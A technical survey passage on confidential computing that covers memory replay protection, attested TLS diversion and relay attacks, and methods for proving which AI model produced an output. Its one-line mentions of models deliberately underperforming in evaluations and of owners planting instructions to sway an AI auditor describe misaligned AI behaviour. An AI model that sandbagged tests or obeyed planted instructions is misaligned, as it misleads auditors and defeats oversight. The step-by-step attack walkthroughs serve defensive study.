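### Memory that detects old data

The direct remedy is memory encryption that changes with every write. A processor can store an authentication code t beside each block of data, computed from a secret key, the address and the ciphertext:

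t = MAC(k, a, c)

If an attacker alters c, the code no longer matches. An attacker who puts back an old ciphertext together with its old code still succeeds, because the two match each other. Adding a version number v, which goes up by one at every write, closes this gap:

c = E(k, a, v, m) and t = MAC(k, a, v, c)

With a version number included, the same data encrypts to a different ciphertext on each write, and an old ciphertext and its authentication code fail the check as long as the processor has the current version number. A server with a terabyte of memory has about 17 billion 64-byte blocks, far too many for their version numbers to fit on the chip. Designs with replay protection therefore store the numbers in ordinary memory, protect them with a tree of further authentication codes, and keep only the root on the chip. Checking the tree uses memory bandwidth.

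SGX on desktop processors had stronger protection of this kind, for up to 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped it on servers in order to encrypt up to a terabyte. Restoring it at that scale requires new processors, so servers already in use will remain vulnerable. Even with those processors, customers would still have to trust the chip and its maker, and anyone watching the memory traffic could see which addresses a program used.

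### Proving who holds a machine

Until such processors exist, relying parties can instead check where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in safe places. Each manufacturer's evidence contains an identifier unique to the chip, and its certificates tie the signing key to that identifier, so a key stolen from an unlisted chip cannot produce a valid report for a listed one. Relying parties have to trust whoever keeps the list to know where each machine is and to remove it when it is sold.

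Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, replaces the list with certificates that any organisation can issue for its own machines:

1. The organisation takes the chip's identifier from evidence that the manufacturer has signed, after checking the signature.
2. It puts the identifier in a certificate, signs the certificate and publishes it.
3. The Verifier checks the machine's attestation report as usual.
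4. The Verifier checks the organisation's certificate and compares the identifier in it with the one in the manufacturer's evidence.

An attacker who presents a report from another machine together with the organisation's certificate fails at the fourth step. The extra check took about five milliseconds on TDX and SGX. The prototype also supports SEV-SNP and Arm CCA, although Sakurai emulated CCA because no production hardware was available. If a machine is compromised or sold, the organisation can revoke its certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

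The certificate shows only that an organisation has vouched for a chip. Sakurai leaves it to the organisation to guard the chip well and to ensure that nobody tampered with it before delivery. The certificate would help the cloud customer most. An anonymous owner would have to find a trusted organisation willing to vouch for them, and an AI company under audit would be vouching for itself.

Other schemes differ mainly in who vouches for the machine:

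| Scheme | Who vouches | What the relying party still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's cloud-specific signing key | AMD, for a registered cloud company | The cloud company's buildings and AMD's key service |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, for SGX and TDX | The machine's owner | The owner's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a Trusted Platform Module | The cloud company and the module |
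| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations, by majority vote | The people who inspected the machine, and that nobody has tampered with it since |

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposed the third scheme, which ties the TEE to a security module whose key the cloud company has certified. Sakurai objects that the module adds its own weaknesses and is slow, taking 300 to 550 milliseconds per signed statement. The alliance's registry comes closest to what an auditor would need when the owner is reluctant, because its witnesses do not work for the owner. But the Ritual employee found that only its first level, human inspection, was operating, and that checking processors one at a time does not scale.

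Guarding a building also does not stop attacks that need only software, such as the extraction of AMD's key seed described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* (2026) showed that a malicious hypervisor could leave critical SEV-SNP memory protections uninitialised, then read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. A cloud administrator who used such an attack on the company's own server could forge a report with that server's real identifier, and TEE Anchor's comparison would succeed.

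## Linking an attestation report to a connection, 2024 to 2026

Even if nobody has stolen a signing key, the hospital's encrypted connection may end at a different computer from the one described in its attestation report. If that computer forwards the patient notes to the genuine machine, the hospital gets the summary it expected and doesn't notice the substitution. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay.

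The usual defence, attested TLS, builds on TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. A TLS 1.3 connection opens with a handshake:

1. The client sends a message called ClientHello, with a random number and a key share g^x.
2. The server replies with ServerHello and its own key share, g^y. Both sides compute the shared secret g^xy, a Diffie–Hellman exchange like the one in SPDM, and use it to encrypt the rest of the handshake.
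3. The server sends a certificate with its public key, then a signature over the conversation so far, made with the matching private key.
4. Each side sends a Finished message, and both derive the application keys that will encrypt the patient notes.

The private key in step 3 is used only for signing. A thief who has it cannot decrypt the genuine server's connections, but can open a new connection with their own key share and sign that.

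An ordinary certificate and an attestation report make different statements about the server's public key:

certificate = sign(certificate authority's key, hostname || public key)

report = sign(attestation key, measurements || public key)

### Before, during or after the handshake

Designs differ in when the machine signs the report, which limits what the report can contain.

| Report signed | Example | Value in the report | What an attacker with the server's TLS signing key can do |
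|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Intel's RA-TLS | Hash of the server's public key | Open new connections and present the old report |
| During the handshake | TLS-a, an internet draft | The client's nonce and a hash of the server's public key | Forward the nonce to the genuine machine and present its fresh report |
| After the handshake | Exported authenticators | A value derived from the completed handshake and the client's nonce | Pose as the server in the handshake, but not get a genuine report that matches the connection |

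Sasaki and colleagues explain that RA-TLS places the report in an extension field of a standard certificate, so the client checks it while setting up the connection. The machine signs the report before the client contacts it, so the report cannot contain the client's nonce. TLS-a fixes this by having the client send a nonce in ClientHello. In both designs, the server generates the signing key itself, and no certificate authority has linked that key to a hostname.

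### The missing identity

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses RA-TLS and TLS-a with ProVerif. Sardar's earlier models of TDX and Arm CCA had shown that a verifier cannot tell from the attestation evidence whose machine produced it. The new analysis shows the consequences when a connection relies on that evidence alone.

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025), a set of slides on the same analysis, describes a model in which the client is also the Verifier. The server is a physical machine with an attestation key, one or more confidential VMs that each have a short-lived TLS key, and a security chip with a long-term key for the machine's hostname. The attacker controls the network and may obtain any of these three kinds of key. The model assumes that the client has the right reference values and root keys, the hardware measures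 correctly, and nothing changes on the machine after the check.

For each goal, the slides list the compromises that would excuse a failure. Leaving aside weak cryptography, they are:

| Goal | Stolen keys that excuse a failure | RA-TLS | TLS-a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the evidence | Attestation key | Holds | Holds |
| Freshness of the evidence | Attestation key | Fails | Holds |
| Authentication of the server | Attestation key or short-lived TLS key | Fails | Fails |
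| Report belongs to this connection | None | Fails | Fails |
| Client and server agree on all parameters | Attestation key or short-lived TLS key | Fails | Fails |

Server authentication therefore fails even when every key is safe. Anyone who controls the network can redirect the hospital's connection to another genuine TEE running the same software, perhaps in another country. The hospital's data is still encrypted in transit, but a TEE that the hospital did not choose can decrypt it.

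#### A diversion attack

The consequences are worse if an attacker has the attestation key of any machine that the hospital's Verifier accepts. Suppose the hospital wants to reach machine A at its cloud provider. The attacker has bought machine B, extracted its attestation key at home, and now controls the network between the hospital and A. With TLS-a, the attack runs as follows:

1. The hospital sends ClientHello with its key share g^x and a fresh nonce n. The attacker intercepts the message, so it never reaches A.
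2. The attacker picks a secret b and replies with ServerHello and the key share g^b. The hospital and the attacker now share the secret g^xb.
3. The attacker generates a TLS key pair and writes a report that contains n, a hash of the new public key, and the measurements the hospital expects. B's attestation key signs it.
4. The attacker sends a certificate with the public key and the report, followed by a signature over the handshake with the matching private key.
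5. The attacker and the hospital exchange Finished messages.
6. The hospital finds a valid manufacturer's signature, its own nonce, the expected measurements, the right key hash and a valid handshake signature. It sends the patient notes, which the attacker decrypts.

None of the checks in step 6 involves A. The IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) calls this a diversion attack and says it was first reported to the TLS working group in February 2025. That was several months before WireTap and TEE.fail demonstrated cheap ways to steal such keys.

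According to a version of the same draft, IETF researchers used formal analysis and found that diversion attacks are possible when the evidence lacks a unique hardware identifier. Checking the identifier against a list of known chips, as Chuang and colleagues suggested, would stop the attack above.

### Relay attacks

In a relay attack, the attacker gets a genuine report from the right machine, A, and presents it on a connection that ends at the attacker's own computer. If the report contains only the client's nonce, the attacker can forward the nonce to A and return the resulting report. If the report also contains A's public TLS key, the attacker needs the matching private key to sign the handshake with the client.

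The two attacks need different defences. An attacker diverting a connection needs a compromised attestation key, which can come from anywhere in the world, while an attacker relaying against a public-key binding needs the TLS key of the machine the hospital meant to reach.

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied relay attacks on attestation during the handshake, using a model in which diversion was already fixed. They tried including four values in the report: the random number that every ClientHello contains, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, and an "early exporter", which both sides compute from ClientHello alone. They checked these four values and three combinations of them with ProVerif, and all seven options were insecure.

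Their test for a secure link, at whatever level, has the form

for all e, k, k′: Client(e, k) and Server(e, k′) ⇒ k = k′

Client(e, k) means that the client associated report e with a connection whose key is k, and Server(e, k′) means that the server did the same with k′. If the keys can differ, the same report can serve two connections. The strength of the test depends on which key k stands for:

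| Level | Key | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared secret g^xy | The two key shares |
| 2 | Client's handshake key | All of ClientHello and ServerHello |
| 3 | Client's application key | Everything up to the server's Finished message |

Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. A report sent during the handshake can reach level 2 at most, because the application key, which encrypts the patient notes, depends on messages that the server sends after the report.

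### CVE-2026-33697

The best-documented case is Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential VMs. *TLS and TEEs*, by the system's developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes how it linked a report to a connection. The client sent a 64-byte nonce in a field meant for the server's hostname. The VM created a new key pair for each connection and put SHA3-512(public key || nonce) into the report. The client recomputed this hash and checked the measurements.

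NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists CoCoS versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable to relay attacks on both SEV-SNP and TDX. The attacker must first extract the short-lived TLS key through physical access, a side channel or a transient-execution attack, which exploits work that a processor starts and then discards. When the entry appeared in March 2026, there was no patch or complete workaround. MITRE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and rates the attack as complex. An assessment added to that record the next day listed no known exploitation.

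Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but point out that the protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE. Using a new key for each connection also limits how long a stolen key is useful. They are still concerned that the protocol's security depends entirely on keeping one key secret.

That key can be exposed without a break-in. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) note in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that software inside the VM generates the key and supplies the 64-byte field, which SEV-SNP's firmware signs without interpreting. A valid report therefore does not show that the key is unpredictable or that only the VM has it. For instance, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, although nobody has shown that this compromised an attested TLS service.

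The problem extends beyond Cocos. By September 2026, the same draft also listed:

- Edgeless Systems' Contrast, whose makers published an advisory on relay attacks in July,
- several Privasys components, two of which the company moved to attestation after the handshake in September,
- a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, which archived the code in July,
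- Meta's AI service, which used only the TLS random number, without a separate freshness check, before its specification changed to a nonce and public key.

The draft counts 14 published entries, but they describe fewer separate flaws. Three entries describe the original Cocos flaw, and five describe the same omission in different Privasys components. The most severe entry, for Contrast, describes a different problem, in which policies fail to detect some substituted software images.

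Sardar and colleagues also compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this. WireTap and TEE.fail are physical attacks, which the manufacturers consider out of scope, so they have no score. The Cocos attack needs a stolen key, which a physical attack might provide.

### Keeping the hostname

*Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) proposes addressing diversion by adding an attestation report to ordinary server authentication instead of replacing that authentication. The server would present both a certificate for its hostname and a report on its software, so an attacker with B's attestation key would also need the hostname's private key.

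TLS makes this awkward during the handshake because its signature message can carry proof of only one key. Sardar's later slides compare five changes to the handshake, such as sending two signature messages or adding a new attestation message. In the model, all five restore server authentication, but only one reaches level 2. That change also puts a value derived from the handshake secret into the report.

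A domain can have several ordinary certificates, so one attested connection to example.com does not make later connections to it attested, as *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS* warns. An ordinary certificate also gives little protection against a dishonest operator who owns the hostname, because that operator can obtain a certificate for any machine, including one whose attestation key the operator has extracted.

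Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor, the scheme in which an organisation vouches for its own chips, solves both problems. It stops diversion by rejecting machines outside the organisation. Sakurai also considers a report that contains the server's certificate robust against relaying if the server is in a building where physical attacks are infeasible. Sardar and colleagues disagree that the certificate provides this protection, because its private key may leak. Physical security makes a leak less likely, but it does not prevent the side-channel and transient-execution attacks in the Cocos advisory.

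### Binding the report to one session

Gu, Chen and colleagues' design, TLSLatch, puts a hash of the server's current key share into the report:

b = H(server role, mathematical group, g^y)

An example with small numbers shows why this defeats someone who has stolen only the certificate's private key. All arithmetic is modulo 23, with g = 5. The hospital picks x = 6 and sends 5^6 = 8. The genuine machine picks y = 15 and sends 5^15 = 19, and both compute the shared secret 2.

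An attacker who picks 7 instead sends the hospital 5^7 = 17, and the attacker and hospital then share the secret 12. The attacker can sign this handshake with the stolen key. But the genuine machine's report contains the hash of 19, while the hospital received 17, so the check fails. If the attacker forwards 19, the check passes, but the attacker needs 6 or 15 to compute the secret. Anyone can find those exponents by trial when the numbers are this small, but not when they are the size TLS uses.

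TLSLatch needs no changes to applications or TLS libraries. A program in the VM watches outgoing handshakes and requests an attestation report only for a key share that belongs to a live local connection. A program on the client lets the ClientHello message through, then holds back everything else until the report passes verification. Afterwards, the connection runs as normal.

The security argument is on paper. For a random secret of ℓ bits, it limits the attacker's chance of recovering the secret from an accepted connection to

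2^−ℓ + a negligible amount

This covers an attacker who controls the network and has the service's certificate key. It assumes that the VM's kernel, TLS library and monitoring program are correct and that y never leaves the VM. It does not cover an attacker who has copied y or who controls a machine that the client's policy accepts, so an attacker who forged a report with a stolen attestation key and also had the hostname's key would still succeed. It also excludes resumed connections, because they can skip the key exchange.

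Sardar and colleagues argue that only a shared secret in the report can stop relays. TLSLatch instead uses a public value, which works because reading the traffic requires the corresponding private number. The VM needs to have generated that number itself, and the monitoring program has to establish that it did.

Gu, Chen and colleagues tested the design on confidential VMs from the Chinese chip maker Hygon. Small requests finished 57% to 66% faster than through a gateway that wraps the TLS connection in a second, attested tunnel. A batch mode sends requests first and then checks many connections together, so it can detect a substitution only after the data has left.

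Generating a new report for every connection can also add latency. *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance*, a post on the forum of the blockchain organisation Flashbots, describes a team that moved from certificate binding to session binding for its security advantages, then found it a poor fit for large systems that need low latency.

### Attesting after the handshake

The remaining approach leaves the handshake alone. Sardar's July 2025 slides set out the steps:

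1. The client and server complete an ordinary handshake, in which the server proves its hostname.
2. Over the encrypted connection, the client sends a request with a unique value, which can serve as the nonce.
3. The server derives another value from the connection's secrets with a TLS function called an exporter. It puts a value based on both into the report.
4. The server returns its certificate and the report, a signature, and a check value tied to the connection.
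5. The client derives the same exporter value, checks everything, and only then sends its data.

The client can repeat steps 2 to 5 during a long connection, which is not possible when the report is sent in the handshake. The client's software has to wait for step 5 before sending data, because the encrypted connection is already open and TLS would not block the data.

Cocos adopted this order of messages in version 0.9.0. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, give its value as

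Hash(public key || Exporter(label, nonce))

and claim level 2 binding. A thief with the TLS signing key can still open a connection to the hospital, but the exporter gives a different value there than on the thief's connection to the genuine VM.

The client still has to make the comparison. In August 2026, Cocos published two more advisories, both rated 9.1, about its attestation during the handshake. According to one, Cocos's SEV-SNP check could accept evidence with an empty or missing data field.

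### The SEAT working group

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises TLS, had formed the Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group for this problem by December 2025, according to *Design Space and Challenges in Design of Attested TLS Protocols* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025). *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) describes SEAT as the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter.

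By September 2026, the candidates included:

| Draft | When attestation happens | Sardar and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| TLS-a | During the handshake | Vulnerable; its authors withdrew it on 23 July 2026 |
| Early attestation, the successor to TLS-a | During the handshake, with later repeats | Still vulnerable, because the handshake report contains no shared secret |
| FACTS | During the handshake | Vulnerable |
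| EXPAT | After the handshake | Recommended |

Sardar and colleagues accept that repeating attestation later, as in the early-attestation draft, may stop relay attacks, but argue that the handshake report then adds complexity for no benefit. Their September document is an individual draft, not the group's decision. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* states that Sardar is also an author of EXPAT. Other IETF participants have reproduced the attacks, some with their own formal models, so he is not the only source of evidence against the vulnerable designs.

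The case for EXPAT is less complete. Sardar was still developing his formal model of it in November 2025, and in April 2026 he reported "no known attacks", which is weaker than a proof.

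## Showing which AI model ran, 2025 and 2026

Even if the hospital's connection ends inside the attested machine, the hospital still doesn't know which model wrote its summary, and the provider saves money by running a smaller or compressed model. As Cai, Shi and colleagues explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), customers of paid model services usually see only prompts and replies, so a substitution is hard to detect.

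A provider that names the model behind an answer is making four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The machine loaded this code | A CPU report whose measurement matches a reference value, and a way to get from that value to source code |
| It loaded these weights | A hash of the weights that the measured code enforces or reports |
| These weights produced this output from this input | A signature made inside the TEE over the model, the input, the settings and the output |
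| No other model answered the user | A check of that signature against the text the user received, over a connection that ends in the TEE |

The GPU's own report identifies firmware and not models, so most of this evidence has to come from software in the confidential VM.

### From a measurement to source code

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how services link a program to its hash, since the hash alone does not reveal the program. The provider publishes source code and hashes of the program built from it, and an auditor compares these hashes with the attestation report. Public logs keep the reports and code changes, so an auditor can check later what ran on a given day.

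The step from source to binary needs care, because whoever builds the program can add something that the source does not contain. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes three ways to rule this out:

- **A reproducible build.** One party builds the program and publishes the binary. The others build it too, compare the results and throw their own copies away. Compiling the program, making the container image and packaging the enclave image must all be reproducible.
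- **Binary analysis.** Experts use comparison tools to check the finished binary against the source.
- **A binary from a third party.** An outside organisation or open-source project builds the program and vouches for it, using a reproducible build or binary analysis.

With a reproducible build, a customer can do the check without relying on an expert's judgement. The build may still include a base image, a language interpreter and libraries from other suppliers, and somebody has to vet those too.

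A provider could run the published program for auditors and a different one for a few customers. If the customers' software rejects any measurement missing from a public log, the provider must also publish the second program's measurement there, where anyone may notice it. The log keeps a permanent record but doesn't prevent the deception.

For some live services, outsiders could not verify even the code that ran. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026), by the developer of a program that encrypts prompts for the AI service Venice, reports that Venice's attested gateway built its code each time it started and reused files from a persistent cache. The gateway's attestation therefore did not identify the exact code that handled the prompts. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?* rated another service, Chutes, at stage 0 because its attestation exposed too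 little for outsiders to reproduce the code measurement.

Somebody also has to read the source code. According to Miller, the software behind several of these services had received only one professional audit by November 2026, and volunteers usually found the problems.

Companies may refuse to publish their source code. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes that an AI auditor inside a TEE inspect the private code and keep a transcript in which each entry is hashed together with the previous one. The chain starts from a hash of the files, so the owner cannot change them once the audit begins. The owner could still plant instructions in the files beforehand to get the auditor to approve them.

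### Anthropic's design for secret weights

Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic wrote their paper for a service in which the model's owner, the cloud company and the customer don't trust one another. The enclave program is a generic loader, which contains no secrets and can therefore be open to inspection by all three. It gets the weights as follows:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and stores them outside the enclave.
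2. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and sends a key service an attestation report that contains the public key.
3. The key service checks the report, encrypts the weights' decryption key with that public key and returns it.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model.

Customers can encrypt their prompts to the enclave in a similar way. According to the paper, if the key service belongs to the cloud company, an attacker who takes over the owner's cloud account may be able to change the service's policy and obtain the weights. If the owner forgets to withdraw access from a retired enclave program, an attacker can also start the old version, pass attestation and exploit its known flaws.

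Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the same loader can serve many models. This saves auditors work, but it means the loader's measurement does not identify the model. The key service controls which enclaves may decrypt the weights, but to infer from this which model ran, a customer would have to trust the owner to release only the promised model's key.

The paper gives design principles and does not describe a service in operation. A Microsoft Azure service addresses the customer's question more directly. According to Bicakci, the service's public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt (the provider's standing instruction to the model).

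### Adding the weights to the evidence

Model weights usually reach the machine after the hardware takes its launch measurement. Three designs from 2026 connect the weights to the attestation report in different ways.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) puts the expected hashes of the model files in the measured container image. A start-up program checks the downloaded weights, configuration and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) against these hashes before the server may load the model.

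In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the measured server instead hashes whatever weights it loads and adds the hash to the attestation evidence, for instance in the 64-byte field. The relying party trusts the hash because it has checked the server's source code.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in TEEs, uses a hash tree to check every piece of the weights as the machine reads it from disk. If it checked the file only once, after the download, a malicious hypervisor could change the weights on disk before the machine loaded them.

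#### A hash tree for 140 gigabytes

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 billion bytes. The hash tree divides this into blocks of 4,096 bytes (4 KiB):

140,000,000,000 / 4,096 ≈ 34.2 million blocks

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fill another 4,096-byte block. Hashing those blocks gives the next level, and the process repeats until only one block is left.

| Level | Number of blocks | Content of each block |
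|---|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 | 4,096 bytes of the model |
| 1 | 267,029 | Hashes of up to 128 weight blocks |
| 2 | 2,087 | Hashes of up to 128 level-1 blocks |
| 3 | 17 | Hashes of up to 128 level-2 blocks |
| 4 | 1 | Hashes of the 17 level-3 blocks |

The root is the 32-byte hash of the single level-4 block. Changing one weight changes the hash of its block, which in turn changes one hash block at every level and the root. The hash blocks total about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights, the same overhead that Tinfoil measured.

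To check one block of weights, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the entry in level 1. It then hashes that level-1 block, compares the result with the entry in level 2, and continues to the root. This takes at most five hashes and doesn't require reading the other 34 million blocks.

The Linux component dm-verity does this. Tinfoil passes it the root hash on the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers, so the attestation report commits the machine to one set of weights before it reads any of them. If a block fails the check, the read fails and the model server gets an error.

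Some dm-verity settings weaken this protection. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, one option logs a corrupted block but returns it anyway. Another checks each block only on the first read and so misses later tampering. A relying party has to confirm these settings as well as the root hash.

In Tinfoil's tests, checking the model made loading it from a fast disk about 80% slower when nothing was already in memory. The check happens only when the server loads the model, so it doesn't slow down answers.

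Anyone can verify the root of a public model by downloading the same version and rebuilding the tree. If the model is secret, outsiders can use the root only to check that the weights have not changed, and someone with access to the weights has to establish what they are.

#### What can change after loading

The hash tree protects the weights on their way from the disk to the VM. Once they are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, and the evidence of which model ran depends on what the measured software does with them. It might compress the weights, combine them with a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour, or accept new ones. SGLang, an open-source model server, has a route for updating weights while it runs. An auditor has to read the server's code and configuration to find out whether such a route is open.

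Some models are supposed to change because they keep learning in use. In *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026), each update extends a chain of hashes:

h_t = Hash(W_t || h_(t−1) || Hash(B_t))

Here W_t denotes the weights after update t, and B_t the data the model learned from. The rule works like the boot registers, so an inspector who holds the latest value can detect any later change to the history.

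The chain does not force a company to report an update, and a company that has to stop for a new review after each significant change has a reason not to report one. Nagaraj also proves that telemetry alone cannot reveal every hidden change, because some changes to the weights are too small to show up however finely an inspector measures the model's behaviour. A hash would reveal them if trustworthy code computed it over the weights in use.

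### Signing the output

Even a report that identifies the right weights does not show that they wrote a particular reply. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, add signed statements for this. They designed the system for parties who want a model to answer questions about data that they won't show one another. Leaving out the nonces, the three main statements are:

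model statement = sign(Hash(weights))

input statement = sign(Hash(input))

inference statement = sign(Hash(system prompt, input statement, model statement, output))

A verifier first checks the certificates and nonce as usual. It knows the question and answer, so it can then recompute their hashes. If the system prompt is secret, its owner publishes a hash of it in advance, and the verifier compares that hash with the one in the attestation.

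Requesting a new hardware report for every answer would be slow, so Duddu and He hash the weights only once, at start-up. They also create a signing key inside the TEE, have the hardware attest the key once, and use it to sign the answers. As with attested TLS, security depends heavily on keeping one key secret, because anyone who copies it can sign a false statement about any model.

Another way to save time is to put many answers into a hash tree and have the hardware sign the root. With four parties, the root is

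Hash(Hash(A, B), Hash(C, D))

where each letter stands for the hash of one party's question and answer. Party C receives D and Hash(A, B), which are enough to recompute the root. If D's answer might be a simple "yes", C could try to guess it by hashing likely answers, so the design can mix random data into each entry.

A measured script collects the hashes after the computation has finished, and the TEE signs them without verifying which model produced the text. If the script hashed one model but sent the question to another, every signature would still be valid. Trusting the inference statement therefore requires trusting the source code of the script and the server.

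More than one model may also contribute to an answer. In the Trusted Model Environment, a second model checks each of the main model's replies for confidential details, and a third rewrites any reply that contains them. The TEE signs the second model's verdict and the third model's rewrite separately, and the verifier needs both statements to know which model wrote the text the user reads.

The same weights can also give different answers if the provider changes how the server chooses among likely words (sampling) or filters the result. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that the evidence include hashes of the sampling and filtering rules and a signed log of changes to them. *KNOX* (2026) applies output signing to AI agents made of several models, so that nobody can secretly replace the model that plans an action or the one that judges it.

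### Attestable Audits

A customer who knows the hash of a secret model may also want to know whether it passed a safety test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, connect the two without showing the weights to the auditor or the test questions to the provider, who might train the model on them. The system has three protocols:

1. **Prepare.** This step is optional. A TEE compresses the full model into a smaller one and signs the hashes of both.
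2. **Audit.** The provider and the auditor each check the TEE's report, then upload the encrypted weights and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and releases a single overall result. It signs this result together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes the statement in a public log.
3. **Inference.** A new TEE fetches the signed audit, loads the provider's weights and stops if their hash is different. For each prompt, it signs a statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

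The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in AWS Nitro Enclaves. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

| | Enclave on a CPU | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
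| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running the model in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it on the same cores without the enclave, and about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 for the GPU comparison, but that figure fits the CPU without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from running a language model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Chrapek and colleagues' measurements on the H100 suggest that the overhead could be much smaller.

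The Prepare step is a greater weakness than the cost because it lets a provider have the compressed model audited and then deploy the full one. The signature proves that one came from the other, but not that they behave alike. The difference between 51.4% and 58.9% in the prototype suggests that they may behave differently, although the two set-ups also allowed different amounts of text. A provider can avoid the problem by submitting the model it will deploy.

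Attestation also cannot stop a model from behaving better during a test than in use, because the model's weights and their hash are the same in both. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations as one reason audits are difficult.

They suggest running an audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each relying party can choose the one it trusts. This makes the result more credible but puts the weights and the test at greater risk, because a flaw in any one TEE can expose them.

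### Proof-of-Guardrail

Developers often change an AI agent's instructions and tools, and repeating a full audit after each change would be burdensome. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attest only the guardrail, a program that checks an agent's messages or actions and can block them.

At start-up, the TEE measures an open-source wrapper that contains the guardrail. The developer then loads a private agent into the wrapper, which controls all of the agent's inputs and outputs. For each response r to an input x, the attestation report includes Hash(x, r). A user who has rebuilt the wrapper can confirm that the response came from it.

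Jin and colleagues tested the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Nitro Enclaves. Verification correctly failed in all ten trials with altered guardrail code, all 100 with altered reports and all 100 with altered responses. Running inside the enclave made each step 25–38% slower. Creating a report took another tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, mainly because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory.

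No language model ran inside the enclave. The agent called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet, and the content guardrail sent text to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, through the router OpenRouter. The attestation report is evidence that the machine loaded the right code, and the wrapper's code shows which services it contacts and how. The report cannot show which model answered, so users have to trust those services.

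The guardrail itself may also fail. In the experiment, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can try prompts against it in private until one gets through. The developer's agent might also exploit a bug in the wrapper to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

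### Six systems and nine kinds of failure

Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, summarises an audit called *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, in which his research group examined six TEE-based systems for AI inference. The group identified nine recurring classes of failure. Kang gives three examples, in all of which verification could succeed although it should not have:

- **The model did not match.** The evidence for the code was valid, but the check did not establish that the approved weights were in use.
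- **Nobody checked the generation settings.** The right model could run with settings that the user had not approved.
- **Nothing showed that the CPU and GPU took part in the same inference.** Valid reports from both can describe two unrelated computers, as when Chuang and colleagues presented NVIDIA evidence from another machine.

These problems are gaps in what the software measures or what the verifier compares, so developers can fix them without new chips. Exploiting them does not require an attack on the hardware. Kang does not say in this summary how many of the six systems had each problem, so readers cannot use it to judge how common the problems are. His group has also begun to prove properties of the software inside the TEE.

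*From Models to Services*, a survey from November 2026, lists verifying a secret model's identity at production scale with low overhead as an open problem. The methods in this section provide most of what a solution needs, but a service has to combine them without leaving any of Kang's gaps.

### A customer, an auditor and an inspector

The evidence is more useful to some people than to others. The table assumes that the hardware is sound, its keys are secret and the service provides all the statements described above.

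| Claim | Customer, such as the hospital | Safety auditor | Treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Can check it if the source is public and the build reproducible | Can also check secret source, with the company's permission | Needs access to the source and independent grounds to trust the chips |
| Weights | Can recognise a public model, or tell that a secret one has not changed | Can link the hash to test results | Can compare the hash with a list of registered models |
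| Output | Can check every reply received | Can check the test results | Can check the records that the operator hands over |
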